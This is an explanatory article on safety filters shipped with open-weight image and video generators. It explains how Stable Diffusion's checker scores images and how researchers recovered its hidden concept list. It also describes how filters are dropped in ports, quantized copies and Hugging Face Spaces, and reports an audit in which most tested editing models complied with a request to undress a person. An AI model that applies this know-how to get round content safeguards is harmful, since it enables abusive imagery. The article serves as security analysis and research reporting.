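# Defeating safety filters that ship with locally run generative models

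## What a bundled safety filter is

A bundled safety filter is a separate program, often a small neural network, that ships with a generative AI model and checks the model's inputs or outputs. Developers include one to block nudity, violence or other content they do not want the model to produce. The model itself, here called the generator, turns a request into an image, a video or text. Hosted generators run only on their provider's servers, and people use them over a network. Developers of open-weight generators publish the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, is the best-known early open-weight image generator. More recent ones include Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage and FLUX.

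Most reasons for running a model locally are ordinary. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions sensitive data that must stay on the premises and places without reliable internet. Consumer hardware can be enough. A compressed version of Qwen-Image needs just under 15 gigabytes of memory, about what a good graphics card has, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, which covers a widely used library for image and video generation.

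A bundled safety filter is installed on the same machine as the generator it ships with. Whoever controls that machine can read the filter's code and weights, change them, or run the generator without the filter. The central question is therefore what a filter can do when the person it restricts may also be the person who runs it.

### One request, from prompt to screen

Suppose someone types "a red bicycle leaning against a harbour wall", and suppose (to keep the example harmless) that the developer has decided to block bicycles. The code that runs all the parts in order is the pipeline. With a filter at each end, it works like this:

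1. A prompt filter reads the typed text. It may be a plain list of words or a trained classifier. Either would probably stop this request at the word "bicycle".
2. If the request passes, the text encoder turns it into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
3. The generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, steered by the embeddings. It works on latents, a compressed form of the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this compression for diffusion models, and it cuts the computing cost so far that home use becomes practical.
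4. The decoder expands the finished latents into pixels.
5. An output filter examines the picture. If the picture passes, the pipeline sends it to the screen. If not, the user gets a substitute: Stable Diffusion's filter puts a black image in its place, as *SafeGuider* (2025) describes.

Hugging Face counts four components in a standard text-to-image model: the text encoder, the generator, the decoder and a scheduler, which controls how noise is removed at each step. A safety filter, where a pipeline includes one, is an additional component. The documentation page for Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* pipeline lists a "safety checker", a classification module that estimates whether finished images are offensive or harmful. The generator works without this module, which runs only after the complete image is in the memory of the user's computer.

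The prompt filter and the output filter each make up for a weakness in the other. A prompt filter saves computation by stopping a request before the slow denoising starts, but it has to predict from the text alone what the generator will draw. For *InGuard* (2026), researchers at Alibaba ran prompts they had labelled as risky through five open-weight image models and had another AI model judge the results. Between 21.6% and 94% of the pictures were judged risky, depending on the model and the type of content. For harmless prompts, the share never rose above 3.2% in any category. A filter that refuses every risky-sounding prompt will therefore block many requests that would have produced an acceptable picture. An output filter checks the picture itself, but only after the machine has done all the work of making it.

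The Alibaba team's own proposal checks the latents midway through generation, which saves at least half of the denoising steps on requests that the check stops. That saving helps someone paying for servers. The design changes less on a home computer, because it leaves the generator's weights untouched, so the check is still a separate part that the owner could leave out.

Language models can have the same arrangement. A second, usually smaller language model, called a guard model, screens the user's message, the reply, or both.

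### Scores, thresholds and two ways to be wrong

Many image filters depend on CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map their inputs to embeddings in the same space. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with their captions. Each training step compares every image in a batch with every caption, then adjusts the encoders so that true pairs score higher and mismatched pairs score lower. After training, the embedding of a bicycle photograph lies close to the embedding of the word "bicycle".

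The usual score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows, so that only their directions affect the score. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the picture's embedding is (3, 4) and that of the word "bicycle" is (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. If the embedding of "teapot" is (4, −3), its score against the same picture is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The developer picks a threshold, such as 0.8 in this example, and the filter blocks any picture that scores above it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code of Stable Diffusion's filter that it follows this scheme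 with a stored set of unwanted concepts, as they report in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

Other filters use a classifier trained directly on labelled examples instead of a comparison with stored concepts. The classifier produces a score for "bicycle" or "no bicycle", and the filter applies a threshold to that score in the same way.

No threshold separates the two groups perfectly. The filter might block a harmless picture of a wheelchair with large spoked wheels because it scores above the threshold (a false positive), or pass a picture of a penny-farthing that scores below it (a false negative). Lowering the threshold catches more penny-farthings but also blocks more wheelchairs, and raising it does the reverse.

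The rarer the unwanted content, the larger the share of a filter's blocks that are mistakes. A hypothetical filter catches 90% of bicycles and wrongly blocks 5% of everything else. If a user makes 1,010 pictures, ten of which contain a bicycle, the filter blocks nine of those ten and fifty harmless pictures. About five in six blocks are mistakes, even though the filter's error rates seem modest. When people who rarely or never ask for the forbidden content get blocked, it is almost always by mistake, which gives even well-meaning users a reason to want the filter gone.

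### Three places for a safeguard

A developer can put a filter on the user's machine, put it on a server, or train the generator so that it tends not to produce the unwanted content. Black Forest Labs, which develops image models, does all three within one model family. In the model card for *FLUX.2-dev*, the family's open-weight member, the company reports that it removed several categories of sexual content from the training data and then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to suppress certain concepts. The downloadable repository also contains filters for the prompt and the output. For FLUX.2 [pro], the hosted version, the company runs further filters on its own servers, some of them from Hive and Microsoft.

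The two sets of filters may do similar work, but the user has much less control over the set on a server. There, the user has only black-box access, sending a request and getting back a picture or a refusal. OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes such a system, in which a monitoring model checks all text and images on their way to the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. A blocked picture never leaves OpenAI's computers. NVIDIA's documentation reproduces the card for an earlier Black Forest Labs model, FLUX.1 Kontext. According to the card, developers who build on the hosted version cannot adjust or remove its filters against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. For the downloadable version, the company has to rely on licence terms that require users to run the filters or review the output by hand.

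A user running a model locally has white-box access to its safety filter, which means they can read the filter's code and weights as well as its answers. They can test the filter as often as they like without being monitored, and see exactly which score a picture received and why it fell on one side of the threshold. They can also run the model without the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external filters as very valuable to release alongside open weights but trivial for users to disable. Partly for that reason, the paper leaves output filters off its list of 16 open research problems for open-weight models.

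Trained-in behaviour is harder to remove than a separate filter because it is spread through the same weights that generate the images. But an owner can fine-tune the weights again, and Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning often undo current methods.

### Rules on someone else's machine

An old principle of computer security applies here. A program that runs on someone else's machine cannot be trusted to enforce rules against that person. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists the classic violation as *CWE-602*, "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security". In MITRE's example, the client, which is the program on the user's side, checks the user's password before sending the server a command to change an address. The server does not verify that the check took place, so an attacker can rewrite the client to skip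 it and send the command anyway.

MITRE's remedy is to repeat every check on the server. That works for a bank or a shop, which has a server. A local generator has no server to repeat the check, because the request, the picture and the filter all stay on one machine. This makes a bundled filter harder to protect than the programs MITRE had in mind.

MITRE still considers client-side checks useful. They give users feedback on what input is valid, reduce the server's workload, and help detect attacks, since a request that the client should have blocked is a warning sign when it reaches the server. Without a server, only the feedback remains, which is a modest but real benefit for users who want it.

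Chrome's developers accept the same limit for language models that the browser can download to a user's computer. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* says that, on the devices where Chrome runs, it is "not possible to prevent people using Chrome from seeing model weights or predictions". Its stated security goals are to keep hostile code from running and to keep one website from reading another's data. It also recommends reasonable safety filters on model output wherever possible, which is consistent with accepting this limit if the filters are there to help the user.

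The weights are easy to find. Android Authority (2026) reported in May that users had come across a 4-gigabyte file called "weights.bin", which Chrome had downloaded in the background to run Google's Gemini Nano model. The outlet added that users could stop the downloads in the browser's settings and then delete the folder. In its sentence, Chromium concedes only that users can see the weights, but the owner of an ordinary home computer usually has permission to alter them too.

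### Who meets the filter

How much any of this matters depends on who is sitting at the machine, and on whether that person also controls it.

Many users want the filter because they would rather not see a nude or gory picture when they asked for a beach or a butcher's shop. They have no reason to attack it, so their white-box access does no harm and only the filter's ordinary errors matter. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) rejects Stable Diffusion's filter for its own measurements because of the high false positive rate, but considers it suitable for warning users and keeping possibly inappropriate pictures off the screen.

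A bundled filter gives a developer who builds an app on the model a start on content filtering. The model card for NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b*, a smaller FLUX model, includes instructions for users to add this, along with abuse monitoring and access controls. If the developer runs the generator on a company server, the bundled filter acts as a server filter because the app's customers can't reach its code. If the app generates on customers' own phones or laptops, they hold the filter and can tamper with it. The developer also needs to know what the filter covers. Rando and colleagues complained that Stable Diffusion's filter came with so little documentation that app developers could not properly judge the risks or decide what to add.

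When a child or an employee uses a managed device, a parent or an IT department controls the device and holds the administrator password, so the user cannot freely install software or change files. The filter can then work even on a user who dislikes it, mostly because the operating system prevents changes. But it covers only the generator it came with, so the user can avoid it by using another image app or a website. Filters built into the operating system are meant to address this.

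A bundled filter cannot stop an owner who wants to remove it, but it can cause a small delay. That delay has some value because many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. Tse and colleagues similarly credit add-on filters with preventing accidental misuse and deterring unsophisticated actors. However, the deterrent is weaker than it looks, because not every owner has to remove the filter themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that one person's maliciously fine-tuned model can spread to a great many users, and a pipeline without its filter is no harder to share.

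## How Stable Diffusion's filter decides, and how its hidden list was recovered

The filter released with Stable Diffusion in August 2022 is now outdated, and newer generators ship with other filters. It is still the best documented bundled filter, though outsiders wrote most of the documentation. The developers published the filter's code but not the list of things it looks for. Within two months, Rando and colleagues had worked out nearly the whole list and written the description that the developers had not provided. They presented their work that year at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

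Stability AI first announced a release of Stable Diffusion for researchers only, then opened the model to everyone twelve days later. According to Rando and colleagues, the researchers' version had no filter until three days before the public release. The company's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, presented the filter as a service to users, meant to remove outputs that "may not be desired by the model user". The company said its parameters were easy to adjust and asked the community for ideas on improving the filter.

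### One picture, seventeen comparisons

The filter first runs the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder, which turns it into an embedding of 768 numbers. It then measures the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of 17 others, which the developers made in advance by using CLIP's text encoder to embed words and short phrases for things they wanted to block.

Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, somewhere between 0.18 and 0.22. For each concept the filter calculates

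score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

where the adjustment is normally zero. If even one of the 17 scores comes out above zero, the filter turns the whole picture black, and the user gets a warning about possible "NSFW" content (internet shorthand for "not safe for work") with the advice to try another prompt or another random starting point.

Suppose a stored concept is "bicycle", with a threshold of 0.19, and the picture of the red bicycle at the harbour has a similarity of 0.185 to it. The score is 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005, so the picture passes. If the developer had chosen a threshold of 0.18, the same picture would score 0.005 and the user would get a black rectangle.

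These similarities are far below the 0.96 in the earlier example with two-number embeddings. CLIP's training only requires the right caption to score higher than the wrong ones, and in practice a picture and a good caption often reach only 0.2 or 0.3. A similarity of 0.19 means that the two embeddings point about 79 degrees apart, close to a right angle. The thresholds, from 0.18 to 0.22, span a little over two degrees.

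The filter's decisions therefore depend heavily on its exact thresholds, which the developers seem to have set by hand. The model card for version 1.5 of the generator, which survives in a copy titled *stable diffusion v1 5* on Hugging Face, describes them as "hand-engineered". It is unclear how the developers chose 0.19 for one concept and 0.21 for another. The filter has its own model card, *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, shared by CompVis, the research group that hosts the filter's weights. Its entries for training data, testing data, metrics and results all read "More information needed".

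In an early copy of the library code for Hugging Face's *safety checker*, the adjustment shifts all 17 tests together. A user who finds the filter too lax about one concept and too strict about another needs to change individual thresholds, but cannot tell which threshold belongs to which concept without the list.

### The special-care adjustment

Besides the 17 concepts, the filter stores three more embeddings, which the code labels "special care". If a picture resembles one of these, the filter tests it more strictly against the 17 concepts but doesn't block it for that resemblance alone.

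To continue the harmless example, suppose that "harbour" is a special-care concept with a threshold of 0.20, and that the bicycle picture has a similarity of 0.21 to it. This counts as a match and raises the adjustment from zero to 0.01. With a threshold of 0.19, the bicycle score is now 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005, so the filter blocks the picture. Without the harbour match, the score would have been −0.005 and the picture would have passed. A picture of a harbour without a bicycle still passes if it scores low enough on every other concept.

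In the real filter, all three special-care concepts describe children. This is sensible because a borderline picture is much more serious if it shows a child. But the adjustment moves the threshold by only about 0.6 of a degree, or a quarter of the distance between the lowest and highest thresholds.

The paper by Rando and colleagues gives two contradictory versions of the adjustment. In the main text, a special-care match lowers the thresholds, which makes the filter stricter. In the appendix's pseudocode, a match sets the adjustment to zero and the absence of a match sets it to 0.01, which would give the harbour picture the more lenient test. Hugging Face's library code agrees with the main text. It starts the adjustment at zero, switches it to 0.01 as soon as any special-care concept matches, and adds that amount to all 17 scores. Bumblebee's *safety checker*, a separate implementation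 for the programming language Elixir, works the same way. According to a comment in its code, a sensitive match calls for a lower threshold.

The pseudocode has another error: it resets the adjustment for each of the three special-care concepts, so only the last one would have any effect, whereas in the library a match with any of the three triggers it. Neither error affects the paper's results, which came from running the actual filter, but a filter rebuilt from the appendix would behave wrongly in the cases where the developers wanted extra caution.

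### Guessing the list

The 17 stored embeddings are long rows of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at one that it represents a word like "bicycle". Rando and colleagues compared them to hashes. A hash is a scrambled string computed from text. It is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so well-run websites store hashes of passwords instead of the passwords themselves.

A thief who steals password hashes can hash a list of likely passwords and look for matches, without having to reverse any of the hashes. Security researchers call this a dictionary attack, and it finds weak passwords very quickly. Rando and colleagues used the same method on the filter's embeddings.

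The researchers first needed the version of CLIP that the developers had used, because different versions produce different embeddings for the same word. The documentation didn't identify it, but they learned from an unmerged change proposed to the library's code that the text encoder came from CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had already released publicly. They then assembled a dictionary from five existing lists, the largest of which held the 10,000 most common English words, ran every entry through the encoder, and compared the results with the stored embeddings. A similarity of 1 meant they had found the original text.

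If the hidden text is "bicycle", then, with made-up numbers, "teapot" might score 0.7 against the stored embedding, "wheel" 0.85, and "bicycle" exactly 1, which ends the search. If the hidden text is "red bicycle", no single word reaches 1, but "bicycle" and "red" will probably rank near the top, and a person looking at the ranking can try combining them. Rando and colleagues kept the ten best single words for each concept they had not yet solved, and found some of the longer phrases this way.

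They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. Their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. They also matched two of the three special-care concepts, and their guess for the third had a similarity of 0.94. Running the dictionary through CLIP took about a minute on one graphics card, a type many cloud companies rent for less than a dollar.

After the paper came out, someone told the team that the list was already public, in plain text in an online repository belonging to LAION, the organisation behind the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. No page linked to the repository, and the developers had not mentioned it when users asked them directly what the concepts were. The team used it to confirm the entries they had recovered and to correct three they had only guessed, each of which was off by one word. LAION's file does not completely match the filter,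 since it has five special-care concepts and Stable Diffusion uses three. The paper does not explain the difference. Rando and colleagues blame the confusion on a young and fragmented field, which seems fair.

### Why secrecy had so little chance

The strength of a secret depends on how many possibilities a guesser has to try. Engineers measure this in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A secret word from a vocabulary of 20,000 has log₂(20,000), or about 14 bits. Two words make 400 million possible pairs, or about 29 bits, compared with 128 bits for a common encryption key.

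The differences between those numbers are larger than they look. A graphics card that tests 20,000 candidates a minute, roughly the speed the paper's timing suggests, would get through all the single words in one minute and all the pairs in about two weeks. At the same speed, a 128-bit key would take around 3 × 10²⁸ years. For a safety filter, 14 bits is a high estimate, because an attacker can guess what the developers of an image generator wanted to block without trying the whole vocabulary.

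CLIP embeddings are also easier to guess than the output of a proper hash. A good hash function turns two passwords that differ by one letter into unrelated strings, so a near miss looks no different from any other wrong guess. CLIP is designed to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so a guesser can tell when a guess is close. For a two-word phrase, the guesser can test single words first and then combine only the ten best, which can reduce the number of pairs to test from 400 million to about a hundred.

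A real hash probably wouldn't have protected the list, because words are easy to guess however well someone scrambles them. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot came with a hashed list of 1,170 blocked words, and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at NYU, still worked out what was on it, according to the university's news item *Banned*.

A hash can only show whether two texts are identical. Stable Diffusion's filter has to measure how close a picture comes to each concept, so it needs the embeddings in a form that allows the comparison. Anyone who can run the filter can make the same comparison with any word. A developer could slow the guessing by choosing long, unusual phrases or by training a classifier that contains no word list. Even then, the owner of the machine could learn what the filter covers by testing it on thousands of pictures.

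### What was on the list

All 17 concepts refer to nudity or sexual content. There is no entry for violence, gore or anything else.

Rando and colleagues had already found that the filter stopped no violent pictures, and the list explained why, because all 17 of its concepts are sexual. The developers could have included violence, since CLIP can tell a picture of a battlefield from one of a picnic, and adding an eighteenth concept takes one more embedding and one more threshold. The special-care step doesn't catch violence either, because it can only tighten the 17 existing tests.

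*Safe Latent Diffusion*, which presents a method for steering the generator away from unwanted content, sorts such content into seven categories, including violence, self-harm and hate. Stable Diffusion's filter covers one of the seven. A narrow filter is a legitimate choice, but the name "safety checker" suggests a much broader one, so someone building a picture-book app for children could easily have assumed that it would catch an image of a severed head.

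The filter misses many pictures that people would ordinarily call unsafe. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open exercise in finding harmful generated pictures, it flagged only 40% of those that people had marked as unsafe. The paper gives the filter's focus on sexual content as a likely reason. The filter also misses some sexual content, particularly when a picture contains a lot of unrelated detail, but many of its misses are pictures it was never built to catch.

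### Harmless pictures it blocked

The filter also blocks images it should allow. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in swimwear, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, none of them sexually explicit. It blocked no images of Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" in the same scene.

All the blocked pictures were too similar to one of the vaguer concepts on the list, a general label for adult material. CLIP learns to associate things that tend to appear together in its training data, and Trump's image evidently ended up near that label, though the reason is unknown. Fifteen pictures are too few to estimate the rate precisely (anything from about 30% to 75% would fit the result), and the team found the case by chance, so it is weak evidence of how often the filter fails in general. But the contrast with the other names is hard to explain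 by chance. Rando and colleagues consider this a fairness problem, because such a filter can block pictures of one person much more often than pictures of another doing exactly the same thing.

They also cite a Twitter user's abstract pictures, which showed nothing recognisable but matched both a special-care concept and one of the sexual concepts.

In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022), who had worked in content moderation, describes trying to generate a dolphin to illustrate a blog post and getting a black square instead. The warning gave no reason. The code calculates a separate score for each of the 17 concepts but returns only the picture and a yes or no. Even with the scores, an ordinary user would have learned only that the dolphin was too close to, say, concept number 6. Boykis could only guess that the dolphin's embedding was close to one of the sexual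 terms.

Boykis also expected the list to grow, since moderation lists elsewhere can be "miles long". A longer list would close some of the gaps, but each added concept is another that a harmless picture could wrongly match. If each of 17 concepts independently matched one harmless picture in 200, the filter would block about 8% of harmless pictures. The real concepts overlap a good deal in meaning, so they will often wrongly match the same pictures, and the total will be lower.

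How often the filter blocks harmless pictures depends heavily on the pictures. For *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), two researchers labelled pictures from several versions of Stable Diffusion by hand and discarded those they disagreed on, leaving 1,697 safe pictures and 295 unsafe ones. The filter was right about 80.22% of them, while a filter that passed everything would have been right about 85%. The filter made about 394 mistakes. At most 295 of those can have been unsafe pictures that it passed, so it must have blocked at least 99 safe ones, or about 6% of the safe pictures, and more if it caught any of the unsafe ones.

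The researchers still chose it for their study because the newer classifier they compared it with scored only 74.30%. Another team decided against Stable Diffusion's filter in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), which compared three checkers with human labels on 400 generated pictures. The filter matched the human labels 59.0% of the time, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion (probably the newer classifier from the earlier study) 73.5%, and Moderation API 89.2%. The newer classifier scored about the same in both studies, while Stable Diffusion's filter scored 21 points lower in the second. A different mix of unwanted content could cause such a drop, because a filter that looks only for sexual content will do worse the more violent pictures a sample contains.

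Real photographs seem to give the filter much less trouble. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four automatic judges over 1.5 million photographs from the web. The judge labelled "SD", which appears to be this filter, flagged 1.18% of them, close to the 0.94% and 1.07% flagged by two newer classifiers. Even if every flag was a mistake, it wrongly flagged little more than one harmless photograph in a hundred. Many of the flags may well have been mistakes, since none of the pictures had an adult-content score above 0.5 in the collection's own data. The four judges also agreed much more on real photographs than on generated pictures, which are what this filter is meant to check.

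The filter's mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) broke down the filter's unsafe verdicts by who was in the picture. Women accounted for 51.61% of the verdicts but only 35.04% of the original images. Correct verdicts could explain part of that gap, if the generator depicts women undressed more often than men. The comparison didn't check whether each verdict was right, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the filter and how much from the generator.

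*Safe Latent Diffusion* rejected the filter for its own measurements because of these false positives. The paper compares the number of inappropriate pictures generated with and without its method, and the filter's mistakes would have affected both counts. It instead uses two other classifiers together, one for inappropriate content in general and one for nudity, and counts only exposed genitals from the second. The paper acknowledges that the general classifier also flagged some unobjectionable pictures.

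### Should the list have been secret?

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the concepts. When Rando and colleagues sent them their findings, the developers agreed that the filter was far from perfect and explained that they had wanted to spare users the explicit terms. The second reason appears in Stable Diffusion's model cards. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert proposed text for the version 1.4 card that describes the concepts as "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". The version 1.5 card has the same sentence.

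Rando and colleagues see some merit in sparing users the list's explicit terms, but think the harm from secrecy outweighs it. Developers could also spare users without secrecy. They could write that the filter looks for nudity and sexual content, applies a slightly stricter test to pictures of children, and checks for nothing else. That description contains no explicit terms and gives app developers most of what they need. The full list could go in a separate file, behind a warning, for people who want to work on the filter.

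Hiding the list to prevent reverse engineering is harder to defend. Recovering it took about a minute of computing once somebody had found the right version of CLIP. The people the secrecy was supposed to hinder also had little use for the list, because anyone who runs the model at home can leave the filter out without knowing any of the concepts.

Hiding the list might have helped a company that runs Stable Diffusion on its own server with the filter switched on, because customers can't remove the filter there and knowing what it detects would help them get around it. But customers can download the same filter and study it, so secrecy protects the company only if none of them do. Secrecy works better for a provider whose filter never leaves its servers, because guessing the list with only black-box access is slow and the provider may notice.

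Rando and colleagues argue for openness even for hosted models. They criticise OpenAI for describing the filter of its image generator DALL·E only in outline, without listing the concepts it blocks, and note that this secrecy had led to suspicions of censorship. Copilot's list shows that those suspicions have some basis. NYU reports that, besides offensive terms, the list contained place names and ordinary political labels, and that Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries had more to do with avoiding embarrassment than with protecting anyone. Users could hardly have objected to those entries while the list was unreadable.

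The case for openness is old in computer security. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Rando and colleagues apply this principle to filters and ask for things that are routine for other software: documentation of what a safety measure does, a public, regularly updated record of its known failures, and a contact for people who find new ones.

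A bundled filter differs from a cipher, which can be fully public because its security rests on a key that the owner keeps. The filter has no key, and the person it restricts holds every part of it. So publishing the list would not have made this filter secure in Kerckhoffs's sense, and people who want to exploit known failures will also read a list of them. But that adds little harm where the same people can already examine the filter as closely as they like, and everyone else gains considerably. App developers would have learned in August 2022 that they needed something else for violence. Someone might have noticed the trouble with swimwear, or asked why a vague label for adult material was on the list at all.

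Secrecy also undercut the developers' own plans. Stability AI had invited the community to help improve the filter, but people can't do much to improve a list they aren't allowed to read. The official description was little help because it refers to "class probability", while the code compares similarities. CompVis' model card still has those blanks, and a developer who wants to know what the filter does has to read the paper by the people who broke it.

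## Why a separate filter can be left out

People can leave out a bundled filter without knowing how it classifies content. Programmers often drop one unintentionally when they move a model to other software, compress its weights or build an app around it.

### A verdict that nothing depends on

Most parts of a pipeline depend on each other. The text encoder converts the prompt into a form the generator can use, and the decoder turns the generator's latents into a picture. Without either part, the pipeline crashes or produces something useless.

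An output filter runs after the picture is complete and only returns a verdict on it. The model card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, a filter for video models, describes this verdict as a true-or-false value, with a written reason when the content is unsafe. The pipeline then has to act on that value by hiding the result or showing a warning. If the pipeline doesn't run the filter, it displays the picture as usual.

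A prompt filter runs earlier but is no harder to do without, because the text encoder receives the same sentence either way.

Developers could make a safeguard harder to omit by having it also perform a function the generator needs. The "prompt upsampler" in Cosmos, the NVIDIA model family that this filter belongs to, comes close to this. It rewrites a short prompt into a more detailed one and, according to NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano-reasoner* page, steers away from objectionable meanings. A user who skips it probably gets a worse video, but the generator accepts any text, so the user could write a detailed prompt by hand instead.

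A check would be stronger at the text encoder. For home graphics cards, Black Forest Labs gives an example that sends the prompt to a Hugging Face server, which returns the embeddings. That server could refuse to encode certain prompts, leaving the generator without the embeddings it needs. The model card mentions no such check, and users could soon bypass one because the downloadable pipeline also includes the text encoder.

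### What comes with FLUX.2

The repository for FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, includes filters for sexual and similar content and for material that infringes intellectual property.

But the company also supports Hugging Face's Diffusers library, where the filters are absent. The model card's main Diffusers example calls no filter. The library's documentation page, *Flux2*, lists five pipeline components, none of which is a filter: the text encoder, a tokenizer that splits the prompt into pieces for it, the generator, the decoder and the scheduler. The pipelines for FLUX.2 [klein], the smaller version, have the same five kinds of component.

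Someone who copies the hermit crab example therefore runs FLUX.2 without either filter, even though they removed nothing and the licence requires filters or manual review. They may not know the filters exist, because the model card first mentions them well below the example, in the fifth item of a list of risk measures.

The Diffusers library supports safety filters. Hugging Face's *Cosmos*, the library's documentation page for NVIDIA's models, lists a safety checker among the pipelines' components. These pipelines can return a true-or-false value with each result. The documentation for FLUX.2 mentions only images as output.

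### What comes with Cosmos

Cosmos models generate video for training robots and self-driving cars. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) introduced them together with a filter system, the Cosmos Guardrail, that is meant to block harmful inputs and outputs. NVIDIA's software catalogue lists four components, two for the prompt and two for the finished video:

1. The blocklist is a set of objectionable words. A program reduces each word of the prompt to its root, so that "bicycles" becomes "bicycle", and rejects the whole prompt if it finds a match.
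2. Aegis is a language model that NVIDIA adapted from Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. It reads the prompt for its meaning and checks it against 13 categories of risk, including violence, weapons and harassment.
3. The video content safety filter turns frames into embeddings with SigLIP, a Google model similar to CLIP. A small classifier then labels them safe or unsafe.
4. The face blur filter finds faces and pixelates every one larger than 20 by 20 pixels, whatever the video shows.

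The face blur filter alters the video rather than just returning a verdict. But the model generates the unblurred frames before the filter runs, so a pipeline can skip this step as easily as the others.

NVIDIA's examples for the prompt check are "A dog is playing with a ball", which passes, and "A man wearing only socks", which does not. No single word in the second sentence is objectionable, and a blocklist could hardly stop it without also stopping a great many requests about clothing, so catching it presumably takes Aegis. Yet the copy of the filter's model card that Hugging Face showed in August 2026 omits Aegis and lists only the other three components, while still including the socks example. NVIDIA gives no reason for the change on the card. It may have to do with licensing, because the catalogue entry adds Meta's Llama 2 licence to NVIDIA's own and the card does not.

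According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Cosmos Guardrail*, the filter is integrated into the video pipelines and "cannot be disabled". Elsewhere, NVIDIA writes that downloadable models give users "complete control" and that the company can see less of how people use them. Both statements can be true if the first means only that the official pipelines have no setting to turn the filter off. NVIDIA's licence also ends the rights of anyone who bypasses the guardrail, which suggests that bypassing it is possible.

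PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software, lists the filter as a separate package, *cosmos-guardrail*, which was made for a harmless purpose with code copied from NVIDIA's projects. If the filter can run on its own, it is unsurprising that the generator can too.

### How filters get lost

Leaving out a filter produces no error. A programmer who moves a generator to a new library will test it by asking for, say, a picture of a bicycle and looking at the result. The programmer will quickly notice and fix a missing decoder, because the generator can't produce a picture without one. But a missing filter doesn't change the picture of the bicycle, and the program probably runs a little faster without it.

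A port can keep the model's safety filter if its developers choose to do the extra work. RBLN, which adapted Cosmos to its own hardware, wrote its own version of the safety checker. It checks the prompt and the finished video and blurs faces by default. According to the documentation, users who bypass it lose their licence.

Filters can also be left out when people publish converted weights. Many people's computers don't have enough memory for a large model, so others publish quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer bits. People also publish adapters, small files of extra weights that teach a generator a new style or subject. Neither kind of file needs to contain a filter, because a filter is not part of the generator's weights. The hermit crab example uses a quantized copy with a compressed text encoder and generator.

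In June 2026, the FLUX.2 [dev] page on Hugging Face showed 320,657 downloads in the previous month. It also listed 65 adapters, 26 fine-tuned versions, 12 quantized copies, and 100 Spaces, which are small web apps that run models on Hugging Face's site. The page does not show which of these come with a filter, and there seems to be no published count.

Some pipelines make the filter an optional setting. Diffusers gives the Cosmos safety checker a default value of "None", which may not turn the filter off, because a program can fill in a missing component when it starts. The component descriptions on Hugging Face's page don't clarify this, because they cover every component except the safety checker. Once one developer has decided whether to use the filter, everyone who builds on that developer's code is likely to inherit the choice without noticing it.

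An app can also lack a filter because its developer never added one. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, audited apps that put one person's face on another's body and found most of them unsafe. Apple and Google have begun to remove apps that advertise undressing people, but an app can have the same ability without advertising it. Many such apps may process images on a server, in which case their makers cannot blame users for tampering.

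### What an audit of public demos found

The best evidence on how many developers keep a filter comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Its study *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined Hugging Face's Spaces, which let visitors run a model in the browser without installing anything. There are about 1.5 million Spaces.

In the first part of the audit, the researchers looked for filters. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on outputs, and none checked the prompt or an uploaded picture. Most of those with an output check used Stable Diffusion's filter from 2022.

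The language model may have misread some of the code, as the report acknowledges. The audit also counted only checks that a Space's author had written into its code, so it could have missed filters in a library or outside service that the Space calls. But such errors would have to be very common to change the result much.

A missing filter matters less if the generator won't produce the unwanted content anyway. The researchers tested this on the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to undress that person. Seven of the nine complied. One request per model can't show how often each would comply, but it does show that these seven can do so without any special effort from the user.

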